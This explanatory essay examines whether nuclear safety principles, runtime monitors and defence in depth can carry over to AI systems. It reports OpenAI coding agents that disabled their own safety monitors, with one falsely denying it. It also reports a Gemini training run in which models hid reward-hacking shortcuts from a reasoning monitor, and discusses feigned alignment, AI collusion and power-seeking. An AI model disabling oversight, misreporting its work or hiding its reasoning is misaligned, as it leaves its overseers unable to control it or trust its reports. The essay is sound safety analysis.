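C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

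The method is conservative because it makes the least favourable assumptions that fit what the engineers believed. If they were right, it assumes the failure rate is exactly ε, the highest value they allowed. If they were wrong, it assumes the rate is just above b, where a bad system is hardest to detect.

If ε is 1 in 100,000 and b is 1 in 10,000, engineers who start out 90% confident need about 8,300 tests without a failure to reach 95%, instead of 30,000. If they start at 50%, they need about 33,000, so the earlier evidence does not reduce the testing required. The method therefore depends on having good grounds for confidence before testing starts. For a neural network, these might include a mathematical proof that small changes to an input do not change the answer. But Adelard considers testing one of the few ways to examine most AI models, so such strong grounds will often be missing.

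### How a runtime monitor works

If nobody can establish that the AI is reliable enough, engineers can still limit the consequences of its failures. Adelard first suggests checking whether the plant can tolerate every possible output from the AI. For example, a mechanical stop can prevent a cooling valve from closing too far whatever the AI commands, much like the passive measures at the top of EKP.5's list. If the plant cannot tolerate every output, engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate and usually simpler system that checks the AI while it runs and can override it.

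Suppose an AI adjusts the pumps that cool a tank, in order to save electricity. The figures here are hypothetical. The water must stay below 60°C, and in normal operation it reaches 50°C at most. A monitor could watch three things:

- **The inputs.** An environment monitor checks that the plant is in a condition for which the engineers designed and tested the AI, for example that the temperature readings are in the expected range.
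- **The AI's internal state.** A health monitor looks for signs of trouble, such as a tiny change in a reading that produces a very different pump speed.
- **The outputs.** A behaviour monitor checks that the pump speed and the resulting temperature stay within fixed limits.

The first two are less dependable than they sound. A program can easily check a temperature, but checking whether a camera image resembles the ones in the training data is much harder, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on such checks. It also warns against treating an AI's stated confidence as a probability. The behaviour monitor is more dependable because its check is simpler. It can detect whether the water is getting too hot, though not whether the AI has chosen the best pump speed. If a simple program could determine the best speed, the operator would use that program instead of the AI.

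The monitor has to override the AI before the water reaches the 60°C limit. If the water can warm by 2°C a minute and the pumps need three minutes to stop the rise, the temperature can climb another 6°C after the monitor acts, so it must act at 54°C or lower.

To **recover**, the monitor cuts off the AI and runs the pumps at full speed, which wastes electricity but keeps the tank safe. Many AI systems do work that has no simple fallback, so a person has to take over, which takes time. Under ESS.8, a plant should not depend on human action in the first 30 minutes of a fast-acting fault, so an operator in the control room could not be the main protection for this tank. The designers also need to decide when to give the AI control back.

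A monitor set to act at 58°C would be too loose, because the water would reach 64°C. One set at 49°C would be too strict, because it would interrupt normal operation, lose much of the saving and perhaps lead staff to ignore it. Any setting between 50°C and 54°C avoids both problems. But if the water could warm by 4°C a minute, the monitor would have to act at 48°C, which is within the normal range, so no setting would be both safe and useful. The operator would then need a bigger tank, faster pumps or a smaller role for the AI. EKP.2 supports EKP.3 here, because the "long time constants" of a fault-tolerant plant give an extra layer of defence time to work.

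Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) distinguishes failures that are obvious to a conventional monitor or a person from those that are "plausible but wrong", which may go unnoticed until they affect other parts of the plant. Adelard proposes starting with AI that has little bearing on safety, then moving to AI that the surrounding system can keep within limits, and leaving fully autonomous systems until later. It accepts that AI may never be feasible for some safety-critical jobs. In 2021 Adelard proposed a research programme whose first phase would take one to two years, but in March 2026 it judged the nuclear industry to be still in the early stages of that phase.

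### Welds and waste

ONR has tried this approach on industry proposals in regulatory sandboxes, where companies and regulators work through a proposed use of a new technology before anyone applies for permission. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers a seven-month project with four nuclear companies, which followed a smaller pilot in 2023. The project looked at two applications, inspecting welds and characterising nuclear waste. Both use image-recognition models that learn a single task from labelled examples and then stop learning.

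For welds, one AI component would sort X-ray-like images into those with and without defects, and another would decide which defects need action. The target is the current industry standard of finding 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence. By the arithmetic above, 29 detections without a miss could demonstrate this, but the system might still miss one defect in ten. The human radiographer's checks are therefore important, but ONR describes them in two ways. The radiographer either reviews every image the AI flags as having an actionable defect and occasionally checks the cleared ones, or only samples the AI's decisions. Neither approach would reliably catch a defect that the AI had missed. The developers also train and test the models without any images of normal welds, so the tests can't measure how often the system would raise false alarms.

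The waste application has two parts. In the first, a camera films drops of radioactive sludge, and an AI estimates from their shape how runny the sludge is. The AI then advises staff on how far to fill a storage container, and the staff decide.

The second part is a good example of a conventional check on an AI. Staff now pick out certain items of waste by eye and check them with a gamma detector, and ONR reports that this process sends nothing to the wrong place. Under the proposal, an AI would pick out the items, and a detector that uses no AI would still measure each one. The AI's detection performance is only about 80%, but the companies want to work faster while keeping errors at zero.

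The detector should catch items that the AI picks out wrongly but, as ONR describes the design, it does not measure the items that the AI overlooks. The consequences depend on what the AI is looking for. If it removes low-level waste from more radioactive, intermediate-level waste, an overlooked item stays in the more protected store and only costs more to keep. This arrangement is fault tolerant in the sense of EKP.2. If the AI instead removes intermediate-level items from low-level waste, an overlooked item could end up in a facility not designed to hold it, so everything left behind would need another check.

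ONR found no fundamental reason why either application would be incompatible with existing rules. It did not decide whether either is safe enough. That will depend on the detailed design, and a separate team would assess any real application. The companies still have to find enough examples of rare weld defects to train on and work out which later changes would require new testing. ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as experience shows which are unnecessary. For AI whose failure would have significant consequences, it reports that researchers have not yet found a suitable way to assure safety, although it sees signs that the right architecture may be enough in some applications.

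## The case against the transfer, and what divides the two sides

The AI components in ONR's sandbox each had one job, and engineers could surround them with conventional equipment and human checks. Sceptics doubt that the five principles help much with a general-purpose AI, which people use for purposes its developer never considered, or with an agent that acts on its own for long periods. Some think nuclear engineering is the wrong model for such systems, while others think it is the right one but that nobody yet knows how to follow it.

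### Can anyone list the hazards?

Under EKP.4, the licensee should identify safety functions by analysing every significant fault sequence, which presupposes a particular plant with a particular job. In the online discussion where Joshua Clymer cited the SAPs as a precedent, another participant objected on this ground. The commenter argued that safety cases only ever cover a stated use of a technology, such as a power station or a customer service chatbot, and not nuclear fission or language models in the abstract. The commenter added that plenty of guidance already exists for stated uses of AI, citing a search of the International Organization for Standardization's website that returned 73 AI standards.

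The invoice agent's stated use fits in one sentence, but a developer who releases a general-purpose model has no comparably brief statement of use to analyse.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, goes further in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI as capable as a top human. Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what conditions each part had to survive and what it had to do, such as output a measurement every so many milliseconds with noise within a stated limit. They also had models that predicted each part's performance from the tolerances of its components. They compared these models with large amounts of test data, so a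 mismatch could reveal something they had overlooked.

Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, the modern cloud computing business did not exist, so no document could have specified how to run one. An AI that could do what Bezos did would be valuable because it could find things to do that nobody had specified.

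A developer might instead specify what the AI must not do. A commenter on the essay suggested a similar approach, based on the engineer Nancy Leveson's methods, of naming the unwanted outcomes and then the conditions in which they could occur. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, the designer has to keep the device indoors during thunderstorms. Byrnes doubts that prohibitions solve the problem. A capable AI that obeys the letter of a list will find loopholes. If it obeys the spirit, a 300-page list is no better than the single instruction "Don't do bad things", and nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys either.

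This argument applies to rules that work only if the AI follows them. It is weaker against limits that hold whether or not the AI obeys, such as the £20,000 balance in the invoice agent's account. But an AI that ran a whole company would need much wider access, and every extra permission allows some harm that the account balance doesn't limit.

Byrnes still thinks developers need high-reliability engineering, because an AGI would have to behave well the first time it had a real opportunity to seize power, just as the probe's sensor had to work on its first trip into the sun's atmosphere. Byrnes calls high-reliability practices the "bare minimum" for meeting that requirement, but admits to having no idea how to apply them. Supporters of the nuclear model agree that developers need these practices, but think it is possible to apply them now.

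Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who study safe AI at the University of York, are more hopeful in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), but they accept that it is unclear which hazardous events the developer of a leading general-purpose model should list. Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether an AI with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides.

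They still think the basic routine transfers: identify the hazards, eliminate those you can, reduce the others, and record what risk remains and who has accepted it. The two hazardous events in their worked example are a model that can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. For each, they ask for evidence from development, release and later use. They criticise existing safety cases for AI for relying too heavily on tests around the time of release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

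Two hazardous events fall far short of a list of every significant fault sequence, but nuclear engineers' lists have had gaps too. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated how likely severe reactor accidents were, but it overlooked several causes, including earthquakes and ageing equipment, according to *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025). Engineers then had decades to fill such gaps while reactor designs changed slowly, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months.

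### Are the barriers independent?

A developer with an incomplete list can hope that several layers of protection will catch whatever the analysis missed. This depends on how often the layers fail together. Suppose an AI system has three safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands. If they are independent, all three fail together once in a million demands:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once. Reliability engineers call this fraction β. If p is the failure rate of each safeguard, the three fail together with probability

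P = βp + [(1 − β)p]³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007

That is about once in 1,000 demands, a thousand times as often. Almost all the risk comes from the shared cause, so a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. Even if only one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause, the three safeguards would fail together about twice in a million demands instead of once.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai looked for shared causes of failure among alignment methods, which are meant to make an AI pursue the aims its developers intend. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest methods train a model on feedback from people, from another AI, or from a supervisor less capable than the model. They judged that the same six conditions could defeat feedback from another AI and from a weaker supervisor,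 and that five of the six could also defeat human feedback. One of the shared conditions is that the model learns early in training to feign good behaviour.

Methods that differ more did better. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which could expose a model that is feigning. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. It may miss a feigning model, but it still works under most of the conditions that could defeat debate. Together the two would cover every condition except one, in which a model behaves well in training but applies the wrong lesson in new situations. Dung and Mai consider it an open question whether debate works in practice.

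They call their analysis exploratory. It uses judgements rather than measured failure rates, so nobody can calculate β from it. They also left out monitoring and other controls around the model, which the nuclear approach relies on most. One such control is a bank's limit on an account, which does not depend on how the AI using the account was trained.

Safeguards can also weaken each other. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed to an example in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. During the run, the model used words associated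 with shortcuts 61% less, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair measure, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned in the written reasoning rose from 11 to 46. The penalty, itself a kind of safeguard, had made another safeguard less useful, because a monitor that relied on that reasoning could have missed about four times as many shortcuts.

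In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. EKP.3 would lead a designer to the same rule, because it treats independence as something to build into a system and protect.

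Both sides can accept the arithmetic and still disagree about β. Supporters of the nuclear model can keep β low with simple conventional checks, but only where a simple program can recognise a dangerous output. A simple program can recognise a dangerous payment, but the checker for a long piece of advice or a large computer program often has to be another AI, which may miss the same problems.

### Does the hazard act against its safeguards?

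Reactor faults are not deliberate, so engineers can often treat the failure of a barrier as a matter of chance. An intelligent opponent can search for the weakest point, so the same calculation can understate the risk. Suppose a filter stops 999 out of 1,000 differently worded versions of a harmful request. A version picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, but someone who can try them all is certain to succeed and can then tell other people which one worked.

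With AI, the opponent might be the system itself. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from internal coding work that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts. Another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several other cases. It has not determined whether the two agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring, and it says it has no satisfying explanation.

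Either way, the monitors were not independent barriers, because they worked only as long as the agents left them alone. The obvious remedy is to put the monitor where the agent has no permission to change it, just as the invoice agent can't edit its list of approved suppliers. The cause matters more after that, because an overzealous agent will probably do its work and ignore a monitor it can't change, but an agent that tends to evade monitoring may look for another way round. The false denial is also a reason not to accept an agent's account as evidence that its safeguards are working.

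The nuclear industry already deals with intelligent opponents. Operators must protect their plants against theft and sabotage, and they plan for attackers with defined capabilities, including employees who misuse their access. Byrnes also lists adversaries, along with temperature and vibration, among the conditions that high-reliability engineers design for.

This is a good reason to borrow from nuclear security, but the five principles belong to nuclear safety. ONR judges security against a separate set of principles. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains, despite efforts to combine them. A designer who used only EKP.1 to EKP.5 could produce a system that tolerates every accidental fault but still fails under deliberate attack.

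Some security measures also work less well when the potential saboteur is an AI. A plant can require two people to be present before anyone opens a store of nuclear material, because two employees are unlikely to share a plan to steal it. But two copies of the same model might behave the same way. Dung and Mai examined seven conditions, including collusion between AI systems, which they judged could defeat at least three of the methods.

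Planning for a defined attacker also requires some limit on what the attacker can do. Planners can estimate how many intruders might come and what tools they might carry, but a limit is harder to set for AI systems that keep improving. Byrnes thinks testing each small improvement does not solve this. If you feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, exploding one with a tenth of the yield would not tell you whether the full-sized bomb was safe. The security approach seems workable for an agent that ordinary access controls can confine. It offers much less assurance if the agent is better at finding flaws in those controls than the people responsible for them.

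### Can a useful AI be inherently safe, and at what cost?

EKP.1 calls for inherent safety only where it is "consistent with the operational purposes" of the plant. A power reactor has one narrow purpose, so its designers can still remove many hazards. A general-purpose AI is meant to help with almost anything, so its developer could use the same clause to justify almost any capability.

A developer could choose a narrower purpose. Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions, stating how uncertain it was, but would not pursue goals or act in the world. Dung and Mai considered it one of the two methods with the fewest weaknesses. It would still fall short of ONR's standard for inherent safety, because a sufficiently capable system that only answers questions might manipulate people into giving it more access,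 or people might misuse its answers.

The main weakness Dung and Mai found is the "safety tax", which is what a developer gives up, usually in performance, to make a system safe. A ban on building anything more capable than the AI of 2010 would prevent a catastrophe if everyone obeyed it, but many would not, because the benefits of better AI are so large. They expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than conventional models for the foreseeable future. They think private companies are unlikely to accept this for fear of falling behind, and that publicly funded projects might be better placed to do so. In British nuclear power, the site licence stops a company from gaining an advantage over its rivals by refusing to pay for safety.

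The cost can also grow beyond what safety requires. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce called the UK the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and considered regulation central to the country's decline as a nuclear pioneer. One of its examples is a radiation target in the SAPs for people who live near a nuclear site. The calculation starts with a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, which HSE treats as broadly acceptable, and divides it by an assumed 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert of radiation:

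0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year

The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, 135 times the target, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 millisieverts, four times the target. Officially, inspectors need not press for further improvements once doses are below the target, but the Taskforce found that companies and regulators treat it as a goal.

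In another of the Taskforce's examples, inspectors questioned the position of the spent fuel pool in a proven reactor design. They cited a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a fundamentally different plant. One alternative would have needed a ramp structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design after much extra time and expense. The Taskforce blames a habit of treating guidance as requirements. When the latest plant goes beyond the guidance, its design can become the standard for the next one, even if the risk has not increased.

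These complaints are about numerical targets and the way people use guidance, not about inherent safety or defence in depth, and the Taskforce describes the sector's safety record as excellent. The complaints are still a warning to anyone who would turn the SAPs into rules for AI. Feakins and colleagues raise a similar concern about Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators could turn safety case arguments into hard standards. They argue that safety cases are useful because they can be adapted to a particular system and its context.

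Guerra and Khlaaf defend strict nuclear regulation. Writing before the Taskforce had finished its review, they criticised efforts to speed up nuclear approvals in order to power AI data centres. They argue that reformers want to abandon established ways of judging radiation risk without tested replacements, and that this could expose the public to more radiation for no clear benefit. They also warn of conflicts of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms that will supply them.

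The two reports disagree about whether the present limits are too strict, but both treat acceptable risk as a question for society. The Taskforce wants the government, not regulators, to define what is tolerable. Guerra and Khlaaf cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who held that acceptable risk could not be separated from how the public sees it.

Such a limit would be harder to set for advanced AI. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm appears to be infinite. Contrary to their suggestion, ALARP by itself does not ease this difficulty. No cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the developer could never stop adding precautions. A maximum tolerable probability would give developers a point at which to stop, but somebody would have to choose it, and the developer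 would then have to show that the model meets it.
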